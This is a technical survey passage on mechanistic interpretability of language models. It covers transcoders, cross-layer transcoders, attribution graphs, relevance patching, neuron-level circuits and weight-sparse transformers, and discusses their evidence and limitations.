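"Fact Finding" narrowed the lookup of an athlete's sport down to five early MLP layers. Their input is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and a linear function of their output gives the correct sport 86% of the time. The layers have to combine the names nonlinearly. If the basketball score were linear in the two names, the scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as those of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The model then couldn't give both real players high scores without also giving a high score to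 at least one of the invented names.

The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons detect combinations of names. A neuron that computes ReLU(p + q − 1), like the one for plural subjects in the previous section, could detect "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and write everything the model knows about him. Each athlete would share neurons with others, but every neuron would do its job in one step. Three results contradict this:

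- Cutting the connections between the five layers clearly harmed recall, so the layers build on each other's work.
- The team deleted neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron's importance for one fact said little about its importance for another.
- In neurons that directly affected the answer, the neuron's own nonlinearity typically supplied only about 23% of the response to the combined name. Earlier layers had supplied the rest.

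A second hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into a vector unrelated to any other name, and later layers look up the sport. Pure scrambling would leave no trace of the sport in the early layers, but linear readings of the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also responded more strongly to the names of known athletes than to unknown ones. A weaker version may still be true, since most of the layers' outputs were 60–70% of the way to losing the linear structure of the names. The team found this version very hard to disprove.

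One neuron did turn out to be meaningful. It separated baseball players from the others fairly well, and deleting it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping", so it probably doesn't represent only baseball.

After six or seven person-months, the team essentially gave up. They attribute this to the task being mostly memorisation. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help with George Brett, who plays baseball, so there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find. The problem was also underdetermined, with 1,500 facts and five layers of about 10,000 neurons each. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about memorised facts than about MLP layers in general. Nanda and colleagues suggested treating such lookups as a black box and studying how later layers use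 the results. Nanda later called the outcome a reason to pursue other approaches, such as sparse substitutes for MLP layers.

### Other reasons a neuron can look mixed

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features are at right angles to each other but 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features. Shi and colleagues don't count this as superposition, because rotating the axes would make every neuron readable. No rotation can do this under superposition, because there are more features than axes.

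Chance can also put two features on one neuron. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes how Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. For example, if ten features each settle on one of 100 neurons at random, there is a 37% chance that at least two share a neuron.

Some neurons may seem to respond to unrelated concepts when they are responding to a single word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron active for both a lender and a riverside may be responding to the word "bank". They compared neuron activity across 407 words with several meanings, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Activity overlapped more when two sentences shared a word with different meanings than when they shared a meaning but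 used different words. In GPT-2, however, correcting for shared words reclassified only about 10% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa call their correction conservative, but on this evidence word forms explain a minority of cases.

Overlap between categories can also mislead. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selects the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that respond most strongly to positive film reviews and the 30% that respond most strongly to negative ones, and finds an overlap of more than 60%. But two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30%, and positive and negative reviews share most of their vocabulary.

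A neuron might also represent a single feature that people don't recognise. A reader of the athlete study suggested that the baseball neuron responds to "goal" because it partly signals "not American football", and American football has no goals in the soccer sense. *Softmax Linear Units* allows for such "alien features" but says it is simpler to suppose that a network has grouped unrelated things together.

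*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions whether directions are the right units and proposes regions of activation space instead. In a ReLU network, all the inputs in a region switch on the same neurons, so the frozen gates of the previous section give the exact output throughout that region. This deals with the nonlinearity directly, but a layer with 3,072 neurons can have an enormous number of regions, and someone would still have to work out what each one means.

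A polysemantic neuron can still be a workable unit for tracing if only a few neurons matter for a given behaviour, as Arora and colleagues found in 2026.

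## Replacing an MLP layer with a sparse substitute

A transcoder sets the original neurons aside. It is a second MLP layer, much wider than the first, which researchers train to give nearly the same output from the same input with only a few units active at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues define it by two equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z holds the activations of the transcoder's units, which researchers call features, and the two b terms are constant biases. Each feature has an encoder, the direction it reads (a row of W_enc), and a decoder, the direction it writes (a column of W_dec). Training minimises

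‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i.

The first term penalises errors in the output, and the second penalises activity. Suppose λ is 0.1, the real layer outputs (3, 1), and the transcoder outputs (3, 0.5) using two features with activations 2 and 1. The loss is 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55. Activating a third feature at 0.5, with decoder (0, 1), would remove the error and lower the loss to 0.35. If the error were only 0.05, removing it this way would raise the loss, because the first term would fall by 0.0025 and the second would rise by 0.005. The penalty that keeps most features off therefore also leaves small errors uncorrected.

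A sparse autoencoder uses the same two equations as a transcoder but learns to reproduce its own input, so it describes what an activation contains rather than what a layer does with it.

### A fixed weight between two features

A transcoder is easier to trace than the MLP layer it replaces, even though both contain a ReLU, because of where the ReLU sits. Autoencoder features on either side of an MLP layer have all its neurons between them, whereas transcoder features are themselves the units with the ReLU. Between one feature's output and a later feature's input there is only the residual stream, where contributions are added together.

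To see what this gives, let feature i have activation z_i and decoder d_i, and let a feature j in a later layer have encoder e_j. The earlier transcoder adds z_i d_i to the stream. The later feature takes the dot product of e_j with the whole stream, so (with layer normalisation held constant) its pre-activation contains the term

z_i (d_i · e_j).

The dot product of d_i and e_j depends only on the weights, so it stays the same when the text changes the activation z_i. If d_i is (1, 0) and e_j is (2, 1), the dot product is always 2, and an activation of 3 contributes 3 × 2 = 6.

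A frozen head brings in its attention weight and W_OV, as before, so feature i at position s contributes

A_ts z_i (e_j · W_OV d_i)

to feature j at position t. A head whose W_OV swaps the two coordinates turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the dot product with e_j is then 1. With an attention weight of 0.5, the contribution is 1.5.

Ge and colleagues call the result a linear computation graph. Every connection is linear once the attention patterns are fixed, and the only nonlinearity left is each feature's ReLU, which determines whether the feature passes anything on. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute the contributions, and those from the graph's starting nodes sum exactly to the value of the final node. In GPT-2 small, they traced a feature that is active inside square brackets. Features for "[" raise its activation and features for "]" lower it, mostly through one head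 in an early layer.

The fixed dot product also helps with the question Dunefsky and colleagues raised about Polish and English surnames. We can list every earlier feature with a positive weight to the later one, including those that are inactive on the current text. For a feature near the input, we can take the dot product of its encoder with every token's embedding. The highest-scoring tokens for one feature in GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

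Like a transcoder's features, the original neurons have fixed weights between them, the virtual weights W_in W_out. A transcoder is therefore useful only if few of its features are active at a time and people can tell what each one stands for.

### The first results

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for three models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the same number of active features, swapping in a transcoder damaged the model's predictions no more than swapping in a sparse autoencoder, though they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. They also mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 autoencoder features and judged each without knowing its source. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. That difference could easily be chance, but transcoder features seem no harder to interpret.

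A stricter test was to work out what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. For one feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, the strongest contributions at the current position came from features for semicolons. Attention heads brought in contributions from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier positions. The researchers guessed that the feature marks semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and confirmed this when they looked at the text that activates it.

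The researchers then studied a known problem, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Earlier work had traced much of this behaviour to the neurons of MLP layer 10. In the transcoder for that layer, each of the most important features is active for starting years in some range and promotes later years. When the researchers kept fewer than 24 features or neurons and set the rest to zero, the features preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised all years about equally, made the result sharply worse, and even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer.

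### Features that write to many layers

Models often strengthen the same signal over several layers. If each layer has its own transcoder, a trace of that signal runs through a chain of nearly identical features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen when a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

Their cross-layer transcoder shortens such chains. A feature still reads the stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder for that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of MLP layer l is

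ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} a_k,

where a_k lists the activations of the features that read at layer k. All the layers train together, because an early feature affects every later reconstruction. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from the words to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

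Small errors accumulate, though. When every MLP layer of the 18-layer model was replaced at once, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test left out easy cases, where the original was more than 80% confident, but also cases the original got wrong.

They therefore correct this replacement model before using it to explain the original model's behaviour on a prompt. They record the original model's run on that prompt, freeze its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and add to each layer's output whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. These corrections guarantee that the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

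The attribution graph for the prompt then has four kinds of node: tokens, active features, errors and output logits. The weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation times the summed weights of all linear routes to the target, whether directly through the residual stream or through frozen attention heads. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

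Two scores measure how much the errors matter. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is more lenient and is the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for separate transcoders for each layer.

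### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have inferred Texas first, or memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together activated features that promote "Austin". The other route was a shortcut from "Dallas" towards "Austin" that bypassed the "Texas" features.

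The researchers had grouped and labelled the features before they tested the graph on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

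The last result is the most convincing, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the answer Sacramento. Some of the other effects are weaker evidence because of how the researchers intervene on a feature that writes to many layers. They hold its changed output fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. For this reason, they consider changes in the model's answer the best test.

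The case was also selected, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Memorised facts remain difficult. For a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues found an early feature for the full name, but also a mix of others, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The graph shows how basketball features lead to the answer more clearly than it shows how the name leads to basketball, the step that Nanda and colleagues could not explain.

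### Weights that never matter

A graph covers one prompt. The fixed weights between features should describe the model on all prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has a nonzero weight, including pairs that are never active together. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed much of this interference. But it also hides connections in which one feature suppresses another, since those two features are rarely active together.

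The fixed weights were much easier to interpret when the researchers considered only features active on sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the size of the answer and another computes its last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" has positive weights to features for sums ending in 5. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit.

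The intermediate features are necessary because of the ReLU. A single feature that sums a contribution from each of the two numbers can't be active for only the pairs that sum to 5. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, for the same reason that a linear lookup can't work for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan.

### Open tools and newer uses

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library that computes attribution graphs for open models. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts an interface for exploring these graphs, EleutherAI released a separate library called Attribute. *CLT-Forge* (2026) adds tools for training cross-layer transcoders, the step that takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours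 for one with 9 billion.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used per-layer transcoders to study Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this consistently. Its graphs contained "accountant" features that activated features for saying "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Freezing all other features made these effects much weaker, so the planning features seem to work largely through intermediate steps, as the graphs show.

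The same study found little planning when Qwen-3 models wrote rhyming couplets. The models often identified a rhyme early but didn't build the line towards it. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represented a rhyme word before the line began and shaped the words leading up to it.

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how models manage stored notes about a user. Even in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, deleting the ten main features for deciding whether to add, change or keep a note had a clearly larger effect than deleting random features. For extracting facts and answering from them, this difference appeared only at 4 billion parameters. When an answer was wrong, using the features to find the failed step worked 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model reading the records. This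 is a useful check on the features, but the practical gain is small.

Other researchers have moved the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes attribution graphs for a Gemma 3 model that reads images as well as words. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, produced much the same pictures after transcoders replaced 32 of its MLPs with no error corrections. This result isn't directly comparable to the 50% match in language, because two pictures can look alike despite many small differences, while a next token must match exactly. In image classifiers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that performance stays close to the original when only late layers are replaced and degrades when all layers are.

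### What the reconstruction leaves out

The most direct objection is that a graph explains only what the transcoder reproduces. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a malware request written in scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request.

Errors are also largest in the middle layers, which is inconvenient because Ameisen and colleagues find the more abstract features there. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. When each layer had ten active features per token, the transcoder left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and under 4% in the last, but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Zhuo and colleagues instead kept the 360 strongest features per token across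 all layers, which gave the middle layers more of them. The average unexplained share fell from 27.64% to 27.07%, and the share in the worst layers fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The older training recipe left 32.17% unexplained.

The graph's error nodes do at least show where the explanation is incomplete and how much influence comes from those places. Larger dictionaries also reduce the error, but they make the next problem worse.

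### Features that change between training runs

If features were natural parts of the model, two transcoders trained from different random starting weights should find the same ones. For sparse autoencoders, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. Transcoders seem less consistent. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found strong matches for about 30% of features in a dictionary of 32,000 and about 2% in one of a million. Most of the features that recurred were close matches for single neurons in the original layer.

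Features can also become too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some contexts.

A possible reply is that the individual directions vary between runs but the space they span does not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues this for autoencoders. It also shows that descriptions can score well at predicting the features of a model with random weights, even though those features don't recur between runs, so a readable feature isn't necessarily a real one. If the reply is right, claims about groups of features are safer than claims about single ones. The Texas result concerns a group and passed a test on the original model, but the researchers form these groups by hand, after trying automatic methods that didn't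 work well enough.

### The right output by another route

A substitute could also reproduce a layer's output perfectly and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which the original layer takes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU units per input. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned those units. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this point and outputs the whole answer. This lowers the sparsity penalty, because one feature is active instead of three.

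Suppose the extra feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three outputs. At the repeated point it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the real layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A graph would wrongly show the second output depending on the first input.

Olah proposes fixing this by training the transcoder to match the layer's slopes (how much each output changes with each input) as well as its outputs. This removed the false feature in the toy example. Olah presents the note as preliminary and doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the slopes exactly, since superposition blurs them.

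Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a computation by skipping a step. Suppose one layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the next layer computes whether both are true. Only 4 of the 16 combinations of the four yes-or-no inputs meet both conditions. A cross-layer transcoder can have a separate first-layer feature for each of those four combinations, and these features can write the second layer's answer directly. The output is always right, but the second step is missing from the graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of collapse in a Boolean toy model and argues that common sparsity penalties encourage it. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour.

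The feature counts reported by Zhuo and colleagues are consistent with this. Their early layers received more active features than their low error would justify, and the last layer received fewer than one per token, because earlier features were already writing part of its output. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their own example, where the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers and the cross-layer graph left this out. The shorter paths may therefore omit steps that the model actually performs.

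The main defence of these graphs is to test them on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature in the original model. When the same changes were made in the original and in the error-corrected replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the outputs better but did slightly worse on this test. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a transcoder has found the model's own mechanism, and each important step in a graph needs to be tested with its own intervention.

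### What frozen attention hides

All these graphs take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the three letters trace back to the words they come from, but "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that this word mainly affects where heads attend. They couldn't check this with their interventions, which also held the attention patterns fixed.

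Splitting attention scores into feature pairs, as Kamath and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku, can supply the missing part. Ge and colleagues had used the idea earlier on GPT-2 small. They first traced an output through the OV circuits and transcoders, then split the scores of the heads that mattered and traced the features in those pairs. In a sentence that mentions "WebM" twice, the first trace showed only that "M" features had passed through an induction head, and the second recovered the head's match on the previous token, "Web".

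## Tracing circuits through the neurons themselves

Using a transcoder, despite its errors and unstable features, makes sense only if the original neurons are worse units for tracing. Earlier comparisons suggested that they were much worse. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found that about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of what Pythia-70M does in subject–verb agreement, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. Arora and colleagues closed this gap in Llama 3.1 8B with two changes, neither of which involves training a substitute for the neurons.

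### Which numbers count as neurons

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier circuit studies used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, W_out g, as their "neurons" instead of the activations of the actual neurons, g.

An MLP layer's output has no privileged basis. Suppose one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates when the subject is plural. It writes to 4,096 output coordinates, which it shares with the layer's other 14,335 neurons. A circuit may therefore need thousands of output coordinates to represent what it could represent with that one neuron's activation.

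When Arora and colleagues took their nodes from g, the circuits were about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness. The importance scores in g also had more extreme values, so the top few nodes accounted for more of the total. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

### What RelP holds constant

The second change concerns how to find the important neurons. Patching neurons one at a time would require a separate run for each. A common shortcut multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts by a slope, the rate at which the model's output changes with that activation. One backward pass gives all the slopes.

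But slopes can be badly misleading. GeLU is almost flat at −0.75, so if a neuron's pre-activation is −0.75, the slope gives almost no credit to the earlier components that feed it. Yet the neuron outputs −0.17, and would output 0 if its pre-activation were 0. The gate at this point is 0.227, and multiplying it by the pre-activation gives the correct −0.17.

Relevance patching (RelP) leaves the model's forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it uses gates instead of slopes, treating part of each nonlinear operation as a constant.

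| Operation | Held constant | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the number that divides the vector | the vector |
| Attention | the attention pattern | the values |
| SiLU(z) = z × σ(z) | σ(z), a number between 0 and 1 | z |

In a gated MLP layer, this still leaves a product of two readings of x. If the readings are 2 and 3, and σ(3) is 0.95, the activation is 2 × 3 × 0.95 = 5.7. Multiplying each reading by its slope credits each with the full 5.7, for a total of twice the activation. RelP therefore uses the half rule, which halves both credits. They then add up to 5.7, but the equal split is a convention, like the one for the square of a sum in the first section.

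Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against real activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the slope method and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. RelP freezes the normalisation and the attention patterns as well as the gates, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from freezing the gates alone.

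RelP's advantage also depends on which units are traced. On a benchmark that treats whole heads and MLP layers as nodes, Arora and colleagues' version of RelP only matched the average score of a simple slope method. For single neurons, it clearly beat integrated gradients, which averages slopes at several points between two inputs. Integrated gradients also needed ten backward passes, while RelP needs one.

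### Two hundred neurons for agreement

The main test used four kinds of sentence. In one kind, an opening such as "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". Arora and colleagues ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each kind and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others.

Let m(C) be the average lead of the correct verb form when every node outside circuit C has its average activation. M is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node is averaged. Then

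Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Completeness applies the faithfulness formula to the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. For example, if the lead is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 4.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. If the lead is 1.2 for the rest of the model, completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05.

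Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at every position, but a circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Circuits of autoencoder features needed roughly as few nodes. In a larger circuit of 500 nodes, the neurons at the subject and the preposition were mostly in middle layers and tended to represent whether the noun was singular or plural. Those at the last word were mostly in late layers and tended to represent the same for the verb. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages.

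This result is compatible with the finding of Ye and colleagues that the ten most active neurons reproduce only 16% of the variance in a layer's output, because the two studies measure different things. The agreement score compares two forms of the same verb, so a neuron that raises "have" and "has" equally doesn't affect it, however much that neuron contributes to the layer's output. A circuit can therefore be nearly perfect on this task and leave out most of what the layer is doing at that moment.

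The attention heads also run as usual in this test, since only MLP neurons count as nodes. A small set of neurons can still have complicated connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed connections instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* traces a circuit in pythia-1b that includes the attention step the Llama circuit leaves out. The circuit has head 7 in layer 13, described in the first section, along with ten neurons at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb. The researchers found 21 candidate neurons using RelP and a second method, then removed three that made almost no difference.

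Replacing all the circuit's activations with their averages reduced the model's preference for the correct verb by 78%. Copying in the circuit's activations from a sentence with the opposite subject number moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's value. The same two interventions on the full set of components under study gave 83% and 88%.

The head carries the signal along a single direction. Its values have 256 dimensions, but intervening on one learned direction had about the same effect as intervening on the whole head, while intervening on the other 255 had almost no effect. This is the simplest case the OV algebra allows, with one direction in, one direction out, and identifiable neurons at both ends.

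The circuit also worked on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, with scores of 73% and 82%, but it failed on sentences with an added adverb. The researchers don't consider it the complete mechanism, because a head in layer 15 and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

The circuit shrank to this size gradually during training. Pythia-1b had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it relied mostly on two heads in layer 15. The head in layer 13 took over later, and the number of neurons needed at the subject fell while accuracy barely changed. Most of ten training runs of a smaller model showed a similar decline. In two runs, the number rose again after spikes in training loss.

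### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement is a simple choice between two forms, so Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas case, which had been studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits.

For Dallas, this left 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions, which an earlier project had generated with language models. The 23 fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, although the model and the units are different.

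To test a group, Arora and colleagues multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling each group except "state" changed the model's top answer, in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step. The Haiku experiment was more specific, though, because adding "California" features produced "Sacramento".

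Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

This account leaves out the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit, and choosing neurons by their descriptions favours those that fit the expected story. In a study of addition, Arora and colleagues instead chose neurons by what they did. They took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and measured how well each neuron's attribution separated sums with a given last digit from the rest. On their scale, 0.5 is chance, and both 0 and 1 are perfect separation. Every digit had at least one neuron that scored above 0.9 or below 0.1.

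As a control, they also tested remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, which are of little use for addition in base 10. No neuron separated these much better than chance. The automatic descriptions did not capture the role of the digit neurons. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. So a neuron with an irrelevant description may still do something simple in a circuit.

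### Transcoder features that match single neurons

If neurons work this well, transcoders may partly be relearning them. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing the weights of transcoder features with those of the original neurons.

A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, w and v, so Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to decide which input direction it responds to. When the neuron is strongly active, its activation is roughly (w · x)(v · x). For inputs of a given length (and w and v of similar length), this product is most positive when x points along w + v and most negative when x points along w − v, so they count each neuron as two features, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder closely matches one of these directions and its decoder matches the same neuron's output weights. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7.

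In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features accounted for 38% to 83% of all feature activations two thirds of the way through the models, and for over half in most cases. They made up a much smaller share of the dictionaries, often around a tenth, but were active more than ten times as often as other features.

Neuron features also make up much of the small share of features that recur between training runs. In the most closely studied layer, about 22,000 features (2%) recurred in a dictionary of a million, close to the original layer's 20,480 neuron directions, counting both signs. Neuron features made up over three quarters of the recurring features in the smallest dictionary but slightly under half in the largest, so transcoders find some stable structure beyond single neurons.

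Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared slopes, which Olah had proposed as a test of faithfulness. In the same layer, the transcoder's slopes had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The other features improve the reconstruction, but apparently not by copying how the layer responds to small changes.

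Neurons can also serve as a sparse substitute for an MLP layer. Keeping only the few dozen strongest neurons in each layer works poorly by itself, but Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one matrix per layer to correct the output. With this correction, the model's next-token probabilities diverged less from the original's than they did with transcoders. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained with a direct penalty on this divergence, while a standard transcoder is trained only to reproduce the layer's output.

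### What transcoders still do better

Transcoders reconstruct the layer's output more accurately than even the corrected neurons. They also represent specific concepts that no single neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each. They then checked whether each unit was active on the phrase itself in the text that activated it most strongly. The transcoder feature was active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

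A standard detection test, on which the neurons scored 0.988 out of 1, did not reveal this difference. A neuron can separate texts that contain a phrase from texts that don't, even if it responds most strongly to something else. The result was less one-sided for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, whose neurons passed the stricter check for 20.1% of phrases. Each layer of that model contains many small MLPs, and each token uses only a few of them.

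Neurons are also a weaker choice in early layers, where few transcoder features match them. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features for readability on the texts that activated them most strongly, but noticeably worse on texts drawn from their full range of activation. The 2022 SoLU study had the same problem.

When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. A transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such features. For tracing a late layer, neurons now seem a reasonable first choice, with a transcoder to help when several active neurons each respond to unrelated things.

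### Training models with few connections

Researchers can also train a model so that its neurons are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates.

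For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched the models for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task with all other nodes held at their average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with the same training loss.

The clearest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One MLP neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and a second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections, and its main components have only 41 connections to the whole network.

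Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. One of its heads averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

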